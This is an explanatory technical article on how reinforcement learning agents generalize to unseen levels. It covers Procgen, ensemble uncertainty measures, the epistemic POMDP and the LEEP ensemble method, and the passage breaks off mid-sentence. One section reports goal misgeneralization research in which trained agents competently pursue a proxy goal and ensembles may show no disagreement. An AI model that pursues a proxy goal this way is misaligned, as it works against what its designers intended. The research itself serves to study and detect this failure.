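# Ensembles and Uncertainty Estimates for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Unseen Situations

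## Acting in situations absent from training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. The agent might be a robot practising in a simulator or a game player working repeatedly through a few hundred levels. Training covers only some of the situations the agent will later meet. The robot may have to carry a heavier load than any in the simulator, and the game player may start on a level it has never seen. A neural network outputs an action for any input, familiar or not, so the output alone may not show that a situation is new to the agent.

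One way to handle situations absent from training is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different data or different random initializations, and compare their outputs. Another is to estimate the agent's uncertainty about its current situation directly. Both methods produce a number that can help decide which action to take, where to explore, or whether to raise an alarm or call for help.

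### One maze and many mazes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for problems like that of a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. At each time step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. An MDP has a set of states $S$ (here, the positions of the walls, cheese and mouse), a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

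A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, cheese worth 10 points adds about 9.8 to the return if the mouse reaches it after 20 steps, and about 8.2 after 200. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

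The mouse can memorize the route through a single maze, so studying anything more general requires a family of mazes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model for such a family, the contextual MDP, whose dynamics and rewards depend on a fixed parameter called the context. The paper's example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, where they are and what device they use. In the maze game, the context is the layout of the walls and the location of the cheese.

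Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, write each state as a pair $s_t = (c, s'_t)$. The context $c$ stays constant through an episode, while the sub-state $s'_t$ (the position of the mouse) changes. If contexts come from a distribution $p(c)$, the quantity of interest is the average return over all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\,\text{return of } \pi \text{ in context } c\,\right]$$

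The agent can practise only in a subset of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$. Hallak and colleagues took the context to be hidden from the agent. In the maze game, the picture shows the whole layout, so nothing appears to be hidden. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training still makes the problem partially observable, and they call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, the usual benchmark for this problem. Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a program generates every level. The mouse and the cheese come from one of these games, Maze, whose mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25. In every game the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses among the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. A single number, the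 seed, determines each level, so the seed serves as the context.

This makes it easy to separate training from testing. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the usual protocol is to train on a fixed set of 200 levels and test on the full distribution, which includes those 200 but has so many levels that the overlap hardly matters. Levels kept out of training for testing are called held-out levels. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels and 25 million time steps for the easy versions of the games, and 500 levels and 200 million steps for the hard ones.

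The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes of updates over the recorded play, which make actions more likely when their results were better than expected. It clips its objective so that there is no further gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value during that play.

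The generalization gap is performance on training levels minus performance on held-out levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. When they followed the older practice of training on one fixed sequence of levels, agents became competent on the first several levels but learned almost nothing that helped them on levels in a random order.

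A small gap does not by itself show that an agent performs well, since a policy that moves at random has a gap of about zero. Raw scores can also mislead. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the image masked out, the agents still scored 5 out of a possible 10 in the easy version of Maze. They therefore rescale returns so that the score without the image counts as 0 and the maximum as 1. An agent that averages 6 points in easy Maze gets 0.2 on that scale.

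### A new level and a changed generator

Suppose the mouse has trained on 200 mazes and now faces a new one from the same generator. The new maze is typical of the family from which the training mazes were randomly sampled. The larger that sample, the better success in training predicts success in the test, so the gap between the two closes as the number of training mazes grows.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in Maze with a changed level generator. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, but in the test it could be anywhere. The agent could not have learned more about cheese in other places from ten thousand more training mazes, because the training generator never produced mazes with cheese there. Such mazes are outside the training distribution's support, meaning the set of situations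 that training could produce. Test levels from the changed generator are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution from the training levels.

A good score on new levels from the old generator is weak evidence that an agent will do well on levels from a changed one. It shows that the agent has learned something common to the old generator's levels, which could be a rule like "go to the upper right corner" if the cheese was always there. More levels from the same generator help against memorization, but preparing for a changed generator requires levels of another kind, and possibly a lot of variety. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, agents did better on mazes with fully random cheese placement as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

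Changes to the generator also vary in degree. The survey gives the example of a simulated body that trains with either friction or gravity varying between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 goes beyond both ranges and is usually harder. Unmodified Procgen does not allow such tests, because the seed determines everything about a level and the experimenter cannot vary one factor alone. Some newer simulators let the experimenter change either the seed or the generation parameters. In Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues' *NASimJax* (2026), where agents practise breaking into simulated computer networks, a new seed gives another network of the same sort, while a change to the generation parameters can give denser or sparser networks than the agent trained on.

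### Two kinds of uncertainty

At a junction, the mouse may not know whether to go left or right, for two different reasons. If a trapdoor in the left corridor opens at random, practice won't reveal whether it will open this time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the problem itself. If the mouse has never met a junction like this one, its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and practice would help. An expert who knows the maze can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so an agent deciding whether to ask for help needs to tell them apart.

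With an ensemble there is a standard way to try. The entropy of a policy at a given state is

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the action probabilities of the $N$ members, and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) + I$$

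The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, which researchers read as the aleatoric part. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the identity of the member and the action, or how much one would learn about which member was acting by seeing what it did. This is the disagreement of the ensemble, and researchers read it as the epistemic part. Here are four cases with two members and two actions, rounded to two decimals:

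| Member 1 (left, right) | Member 2 (left, right) | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In the top three rows, the averaged policy gives left and right equal probability, so the total alone cannot distinguish these rows, but the split can. In the top row, each member strongly favours a different corridor. In the second row, both members are indifferent, so there is no disagreement.

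In the third row, each member leans towards a different corridor, yet disagreement is almost zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists this as a known weakness of mutual information, which comes out too low when the members' predictions are diffuse but distinct. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism, that the measure is not at its highest under complete ignorance. Disagreement would be 0.19 nats if the members' probabilities of going left were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.69 nats if half the members were certain of left and half certain of right.

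In the bottom row, the members are confident and nearly agree, yet no other pair with the same total uncertainty could disagree more. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) derive this constraint in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. For $N$ members, it applies only where the average entropy is below $(\ln 2)/N$, so adding members loosens it. They prove this for two options; for more, it rests on a conjecture that their simulations support. Disagreement also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of actions, whichever is smaller. Disagreement between two members can therefore never exceed 0.69 nats, even with Procgen's 15 actions, and an alarm threshold tuned for one ensemble size may not suit another.

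The aleatoric–epistemic split is also harder to interpret when the probabilities belong to a policy. Procgen's games have deterministic transitions, so the ensemble members' average entropy cannot measure chance in the game. It may be high because two routes to the cheese are equally short, or because the PPO setup of Cobbe and colleagues adds a small bonus for randomness to keep the agent exploring. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, which seems right for policies.

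Researchers disagree about how much these defects matter in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites successful uses of mutual information to detect OOD inputs and misclassifications. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators perform near chance when aleatoric uncertainty is non-trivial. The same problem could affect a policy that is often split between equally good moves.

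### Losing the way and pursuing the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in situations absent from its training. In capability misgeneralization, the agent acts incompetently, like a mouse that bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues' mice did this when they navigated the maze to the empty upper right corner even though the cheese was elsewhere. Agents in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, likewise ran past a coin that had been moved.

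Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. In the first, the agent is optimizing some reward function, not necessarily the intended one. In the second, it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low in the test and the goal-directed explanation fits the paths better on average. Two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Training must be varied enough to make the agent competent, and there must be a proxy, such as the corner, that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterwards.

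The distinction matters because the usual improvements address only competence. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned, biased model of the reward. A better world model would help the agent make fewer planning mistakes, but it would also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Every reward in training was equally consistent with "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line", and something about the network or the training method made the mouse favour colour.

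An ensemble might detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal. If some members had learned colour and others shape, they would head for different objects and disagreement would rise. But all the members might learn the same feature. Langosco and colleagues saw their agents' mistaken behaviour consistently across several random training seeds, which suggests that the mice in an ensemble could all walk confidently past the cheese, with disagreement close to zero. This raises the questions of how an agent should act on its uncertainty and whether that uncertainty appears at all when the goal is wrong.

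## Guessing labels for unseen images, and the epistemic POMDP

A trained mouse in a new maze will sometimes take a wrong turn, and its score then depends on what it does next. Ghosh and colleagues studied this problem in a game without navigation. In each episode, the agent sees one image from FashionMNIST and guesses its label. The dataset contains small images of clothing with ten labels, such as "coat" and "sandal". A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent must guess again for the same image, for up to 20 steps. The return is therefore minus the number of wrong guesses. The image is the context, and it has only one correct label, so nothing appears to be hidden from the agent.

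The agent trained on 10,000 images and was tested on the dataset's separate test images. If every episode ended after one guess, this would be ordinary image classification. The game differs only in that the agent gets more tries and can tell when a guess has failed.

### Why the agent repeats its mistake

Ghosh and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. The image stays the same after a wrong guess, so the network chooses the same label again. An agent that misses on the first try therefore misses 20 times. If its first guess were right for 90% of test images, it would average −2 per image. An agent with the same first-guess accuracy that always corrected a miss on its second try would average −0.1.

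Poor exploration cannot explain this, because the agent's stored experience included every possible guess for every training image before training began. Other standard algorithms have the same problem. In any MDP, some deterministic policy without memory does at least as well as every policy with memory. Once the agent has learned the labels of all 10,000 training images, it never needs to know what to do after a wrong guess. Adding memory to the network would not help by itself, because training would not reward the agent for using it.

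The comparison included two variants of the agent. One followed the DQN for the first guess and then picked at random from all ten labels. The other used elimination, trying each label once in the order ranked by a classifier with the same architecture. All three agents did equally well on the training images, but both variants beat the plain DQN on the test images because they make fewer mistakes when the first guess is wrong. In that case, random guessing makes about 8.8 wrong guesses in expectation and elimination makes at most 9, compared with 20 for the DQN. The researchers wrote both rules by hand, so the experiment is evidence that better behaviour was possible with the same training images, but not that an algorithm would learn it.

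Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar failure in mazes, in which agents that see the whole maze from above run into a wall or double back, then keep repeating the mistake and never reach the goal.

### The epistemic POMDP

The training labels are consistent with many ways of labelling all the other pictures. One labelling might call an unseen picture a T-shirt, and another might call it a coat. The agent does not know which labelling the game uses, and this ignorance can be written down as a decision problem of its own. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. The epistemic POMDP works as follows:

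1. Start with a prior $P(M)$, a probability for each environment $M$ that the agent might face. In the guessing game, each $M$ is a complete labelling of all pictures. In Maze, each $M$ is a whole family of mazes with its rules and rewards, and not a single maze.
2. Let $D$ be what the agent can learn from the training contexts. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to give a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. In the guessing game, this removes every labelling that conflicts with a training label and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
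3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment $M$ from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Show the agent the ordinary state $s_t$, but not $M$. The full state is the pair $(M, s_t)$.

Rahme, who co-wrote the paper, explains in the thesis *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) that the agent sees the whole picture and lacks only the identity of the labeller. If all the labellers in the posterior agree on a label, the agent can give it, but otherwise it needs a strategy that works well on average across them.

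A policy's return in the epistemic POMDP is an average over the posterior:

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

A policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the test, because both average the policy's return in each possible environment $M$, weighted by $P(M \mid D)$, the probability that $M is the real environment given only the training data $D$. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best policy for the test, given what the agent could learn in training.

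The equality requires a well-specified prior, which means that the real environment must be a random draw from $P(M)$. This is an idealization, since nobody knows the distribution that real environments come from. If the prior gives an environment zero probability, no amount of data can raise it. For example, if every environment in the prior had the cheese in the upper right corner, the equality would not apply to a test with the cheese elsewhere.

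The reward function is part of $M$, so the posterior can also express uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the prior gave substantial probability to each of "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", and the cheese was always in the corner during training. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the best policy would visit one of the two places and, if the episode did not end there, go on to the other. Standard training does not reward the mouse for learning this, because one trip is enough in every training maze.

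The problem of acting under a probability distribution over environments is older and is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats the epistemic POMDP as a special case that focuses on performance at test time. The test is a single episode, so the agent has little time to benefit from exploration. Thompson sampling, a classic method that draws one environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the real one, is a poor fit because it does well in the long run but can lose a lot of reward early on.

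The epistemic POMDP also resembles meta-RL, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the tasks in meta-RL actually vary, while the epistemic POMDP has one real environment and the variation reflects only what the agent doesn't know about it.

### The best guesses with and without memory

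For a single picture, let $p(y)$ be the posterior probability that the correct label is $y$. An agent with memory should never repeat a label, so it only has to choose an order. The best strategy for this game is elimination in decreasing order of $p(y)$, which minimizes the expected number of wrong guesses.

An agent without memory must use the same probabilities $\pi(y)$ at every step. If the correct label is $y$, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average before it succeeds, ignoring the time limit. Averaging over the possible labels gives the expected number of wrong guesses:

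$$W(\pi) = \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)} - 1\right)$$

To minimize $W$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$-\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)^2} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)}$$

The square root makes the agent try unlikely labels more often than it would if it guessed labels in proportion to their probabilities. This helps because an agent that rarely tries the correct label can take a very long time to find it.

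Suppose a picture is a coat with probability 0.64 and a T-shirt with probability 0.36. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess coat with probability 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and T-shirt with probability 0.43. The expected number of wrong guesses is then $1.4^2 - 1 = 0.96$. Here is how other strategies compare:

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Coat, then T-shirt (elimination) | 0.36 |
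| Square-root rule (0.57, 0.43) | 0.96 |
| Equal probabilities (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Probabilities equal to the posterior (0.64, 0.36) | 1.00 |
| Coat for all 20 steps | 7.2 |

In this example, any reasonable amount of randomness removes most of the loss from repeating guesses, and memory removes most of the rest. The exact form of the random rule makes little difference.

The square-root rule is optimal only when there is no time limit and later rewards count in full. With a limit, repeating the most likely label can be better. Suppose one label has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. Over 20 steps, repeating the top label gives an average of 1.8 wrong guesses, the square-root rule about 1.9, and elimination 0.45. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary classification because only the first guess counts, so the best policy is always to choose the most likely label.

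### Two possible environments

An agent that can't work out the best policy for the epistemic POMDP might instead use one that is optimal in most of the possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which this fails badly. The agent can "stay", which always gives a reward of 0, or "switch". Switching gives a reward of 1 at every step in environment A, which has probability 99%, and −199 at every step in environment B, which has probability 1%.

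"Always switch" is optimal with probability 99%, but its expected reward per step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. A policy that chooses at random switches half the time and averages −0.5, and "always stay" gets 0. The ranking is the same for any small probability $\varepsilon$ of environment B, provided the loss there is greater than $1/\varepsilon - 1$. An agent that is probably right can therefore still have a terrible expected return if the loss in the rare case is large enough.

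Memory changes the best policy here too. An agent that observed its rewards could switch once, then keep switching only if it had earned 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected return would be about 97, compared with −100 for always switching and 0 for always staying.

In another example, the best policy without memory takes an action that is optimal in neither of two equally likely environments. Staying again earns 0, but there are now two ways to switch:

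| Action | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Switch 1 is optimal in A and switch 2 in B, but a policy that cannot remember what happened should always stay. If each member of an ensemble learned the optimal policy for one of the environments, none of them would ever stay, so no vote or average over their choices could produce the best action. Training the members separately and combining them afterwards may therefore not be enough. LEEP, Ghosh and colleagues' ensemble method, links the members during training.

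They also give a more concrete example, in which a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so reading the map is the better strategy in training. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, even though that was never the best choice in training.

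### Why a uniform entropy bonus is not enough

Randomness helped in the guessing game, and a simple way to add it is to increase the entropy bonus that many RL algorithms already use. This gives the right amount of randomness in the special case where the rewards happen to encode the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, with reward $r_k$ for action $k$, and maximizes reward plus entropy. Its best policy is $\pi(k) \propto e^{r_k}$, which matches the square-root rule for a guessing game in which answer $k$ has posterior probability proportional to $e^{2r_k}$.

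In general they don't. Ghosh and colleagues' counterexample is a tree of junctions with $n$ levels, where the agent goes left or right at each level. The reward is at the far left of the bottom row in one possible environment and at the far right in the other. The agent returns to the top whenever it reaches the wrong place. The best policy without memory goes left or right with equal probability at the top, then always goes left in the left half of the tree and right in the right half. It finds the reward on half of its passes. A deterministic policy follows the same path every time, so it can succeed in only one of the two environments.

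Now suppose the policy takes its less likely direction at least 10% of the time at every junction. Its chance of success on each pass is at most $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$, which is about 7% for 20 levels and approaches zero as the tree gets deeper. The agent needs randomness only at the top, where it does not know which way to go, but a uniform bonus rewards randomness equally at every junction.

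The proof concerns policies that remain random everywhere. An entropy bonus is only an incentive, so a trained agent may still become nearly deterministic where the reward for doing so is large. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that their analysis may explain why adding noise during training often improves generalization in practice. But an agent cannot learn from the rewards in familiar mazes how random to be in unfamiliar ones. It needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty to act decisively in mazes like those from training and try different routes elsewhere.

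### Hedging or inferring the context

The memoryless policies above all hedge by using one fixed rule that does tolerably well across the possible environments. An agent with memory can instead use what happens during the episode to work out which environment it is in, and this can greatly increase its return. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a tree of depth $d$ with $2^{d-1}$ equally likely places for the reward. A policy that ignores feedback has an expected return of at most $1/2^{d-1}$, or about 0.001 for $d = 11$, while one that rules out each place that fails has an expected return of 1. *ECHO* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for agents that receive new evidence from their environment after every action.

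Zhang and colleagues apply this to language models, which often solve problems by trying an approach and backtracking. In a toy version, a small network had to output the symbol in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps. It was trained on the prompts 0 and 1 and tested on 2. With standard RL, the network memorized the answers 000 and 111 and failed the test. It did well on the new prompt when trained with their method, BARL, which rewards moving on from answers that have already failed.

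The gains on real mathematics problems were much smaller. Across four benchmarks, BARL raised the average accuracy of three language models by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points compared with GRPO, a standard RL method for such models. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes the agent finds out whether each attempt succeeded. But a model working on a mathematics problem gets no reward at test time, so it has to judge its own attempts.

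Hedging works in the guessing game because a wrong guess doesn't change the picture, so the agent can try again. In a control problem, a wrong action may undo the progress made by a right one. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) studies robots whose motors may be wired backwards, so that the same command has opposite effects in two contexts. The robot does not observe which context it is in, whereas the agent in the guessing game sees the context (the picture) but does not know its label. Both agents lack some of the information that determines what their actions will do.

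Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of a memoryless policy with normal wiring, and let $-\pi$ be the same policy with every action reversed. With reversed wiring, $\pi$ does exactly what $-\pi$ would do normally. If the two contexts are equally likely, the average return is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi) + J(-\pi)\right]$$

Reversing a policy that drives a cart towards its target gives a policy that drives the cart away. If reaching the target is worth 100 and driving away is worth 0, the average return is 50. Mixing the two policies at each step doesn't help, since the pushes tend to cancel. Benad and colleagues assume that a policy and its reverse cannot both make much progress, and under this assumption no memoryless policy can have a high average return.

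Their experiments fit this account. They rescaled returns using fixed lower and upper bounds for each environment and compared several methods:

| Method | One policy can suit all contexts | Contexts need incompatible actions |
|---|---|---|
| One memoryless policy trained across contexts | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent agent (Amago) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Inferred context with a hypernetwork (DMA*-SH) | 0.76 | 0.80 |

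Amago's recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps, which was enough to avoid the large drop. DMA*-SH infers the context explicitly, using an encoder that summarizes a short window of recent states, actions and state changes as a vector. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for other networks) uses this vector to adjust the policy. The encoder and hypernetwork learn only by predicting how the state will change next, so the vector has to capture how the robot responds to commands.

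Inference is also risky when contexts call for opposite actions. An agent that slightly misjudges a robot's weight may make its movements a little too strong or too weak, but one that misjudges the direction of the wiring confidently drives the robot the wrong way.

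## LEEP: policies trained on different samples of levels

For a game like Maze, nobody can write down the posterior over environments or solve the epistemic POMDP exactly. In 2021 Ghosh and colleagues proposed a rough approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains several policies on different samples of the training levels and penalizes each one for departing from a combined policy, which then acts at test time. Other researchers had already trained linked policies on separate tasks or groups of levels, though mostly for other reasons.

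### Earlier ensembles of linked policies

Several of these methods measure the difference between two policies $p$ and $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and large when $p$ often takes an action that $q$ almost never takes.

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst et al., 2017) is a method for learning several tasks at once, such as eight mazes with different layouts. A single network often does badly at this because the updates for one task interfere with those for another. Distral gives each task its own policy and adds a shared policy. Each task policy maximizes its task's reward, with an entropy bonus and a penalty on its KL divergence from the shared policy. The shared policy learns to imitate the mixture of the task policies.

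In a small world of two rooms joined by a corridor, each task put the goal in a different place. Distral's shared policy learned to keep walking in the same direction along the corridor, which helps wherever the goal is. Distral also learned faster and scored higher than its baselines on 3D mazes and navigation tasks. On a set of laser-tag games that had less in common, it was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each game.

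Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017) split up a single task with varied starting states in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block placed anywhere in a 30 cm square. TRPO, a standard algorithm, could learn this only when the square was 4 cm wide, because different positions require different movements and the combined learning signal is very noisy. The divide-and-conquer algorithm sorts the starting states into four groups, trains one policy per group, and penalizes the KL divergence between every pair of policies. Every 100 iterations, it trains a central policy to imitate all four, then restarts the four from that policy. The central policy's average return on the picking task was 55.3, compared with 23.0 for a version of Distral and 0.5 for TRPO. The four final policies, each used on its own group, averaged 56.6, so merging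 them lowered the return only slightly.

Distral and divide-and-conquer RL both train separate policies to do well on a known set of tasks or starting states. LEEP is meant to help even an agent that already does well in training. Its policies represent different guesses about an unknown environment, and it links them because the best policy for that environment may be one that none of them would learn alone.

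Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had a purpose closer to LEEP's. They were concerned about agents that "speed-run" CoinRun levels. An agent that recognizes a level can take a running jump because it has learned that there is no hazard where it will land, but the same habit is dangerous on a new level. They prove that the best policy for a finite set of levels may depend on recognizing the level, and they bound the average gap between the training levels and the full distribution:

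$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{m}\,\mathrm{MI}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training levels, $C$ is the width of the range of possible returns, and MI is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the policy. The bound is tighter when the policy depends less on which levels it was trained on.

The instance-agnostic policy ensemble splits 500 levels into 10 groups. A shared network summarizes the episode so far, and 10 small output layers turn the summary into 10 policies, each trained only on its own group. The average of the 10 policies selects the actions on all levels, in both training and testing. If one policy has memorized a risky jump, the ensemble will therefore rarely make that jump unless the other policies also give it a high probability. Since each policy is trained on actions selected by the average, the algorithm reweights the data to correct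 for the mismatch.

The coin is worth 10 points, so a return of 7.5 means that the agent reached it on 75% of levels:

| Training method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Weight penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Instance-agnostic ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

Cutout, which blanks out patches of the image during training, achieved about two thirds of the ensemble's gain over the baseline when combined with a penalty on large weights. The ensemble did worse on new levels, and its members agreed less, when each member collected its own data. Bertran and colleagues tested only on CoinRun, and one reviewer wrote in the NeurIPS reviews of *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that another environment would have strengthened the paper significantly.

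### How LEEP trains and combines its members

LEEP works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ samples from the training levels with replacement, so that a sample contains some levels more than once and others not at all.
2. Create one policy for each sample.
3. Let each member play levels from its own sample.
4. Update each member with PPO on its own play, adding a penalty for diverging from the combined policy.
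5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training ends, then use the combined policy in the test.

The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

Member $i$ maximizes

$$\text{PPO objective} + \beta H(\pi_i) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

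where $\beta$ sets the size of the entropy bonus and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty. Each update treats the combined policy as fixed.

Step 1 is the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data collected. A sample of 200 draws with replacement from 200 levels contains about 127 different levels on average, and any two such samples share about 80 levels. LEEP treats each sample as if it were a separate environment drawn from the posterior.

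Member 1 may have memorized the route through a maze that member 2 has never trained on. If they favour different directions at a junction, the combined policy gives both directions a substantial probability, and the penalty discourages member 1 from putting nearly all its probability on its own choice. Each member's levels therefore serve partly as held-out levels for the others. As a result, training favours hedging between actions, which ordinary PPO training does not do once the policy has learned the training levels.

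Resampling the training levels cannot add information they lack. If the cheese is always in the upper right corner, it is there in every sample too. The policies might still disagree when the cheese is elsewhere, since they can differ for other reasons, such as their random initial weights. But none of them would have seen evidence that the reward comes from the cheese rather than the corner.

### Why the maximum matters

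Suppose that four members reach a junction. Three of them go left with probability 0.9, and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The average of their policies is (0.7, 0.3). The highest probability for each direction is 0.9, so the normalized maximum is (0.5, 0.5). The choice also affects the penalty for each member:

| Combined policy | Left, right | Penalty for each of the three | Penalty for the fourth |
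|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Normalized maximum | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With averaging, the fourth member's penalty is almost seven times as large as the others', so training pushes it towards the majority. With the maximum, all four members have the same penalty, which pushes them to be less certain. How the members are split between the two directions doesn't affect the maximum. If one member out of 20 disagreed with the rest, the result would still be (0.5, 0.5), whereas averaging would give that member's direction a probability of only 0.14.

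The maximum ignores how many members favor each side, which is not always an advantage. Suppose the mouse returns to the junction after each wrong choice, as in the guessing game. With the averaged policy, it needs an average of 1.4 tries if left, the majority's choice, is correct and 3.3 if right is correct, compared with 2 in either case with the maximum. Averaging is therefore better only if the majority is correct more than 70% of the time. If each member were equally likely to be correct, the majority would be correct 75% of the time and averaging would be slightly better. But four networks that share many of their training levels may also share a mistake, so a three-to-one vote is weak evidence for three-to-one odds, and the maximum protects against a majority that is wrong more often than its size suggests.

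### A lower bound on return

Ghosh and colleagues justify linking the members with two results about a simplified problem. Draw $n$ environments $M_1, \dots, M_n$ from the posterior, and let each episode take place in one of them, chosen at random. They call this the empirical epistemic POMDP. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in it. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward, Proposition 6.1 gives a lower bound for any memoryless policies $\pi, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$:

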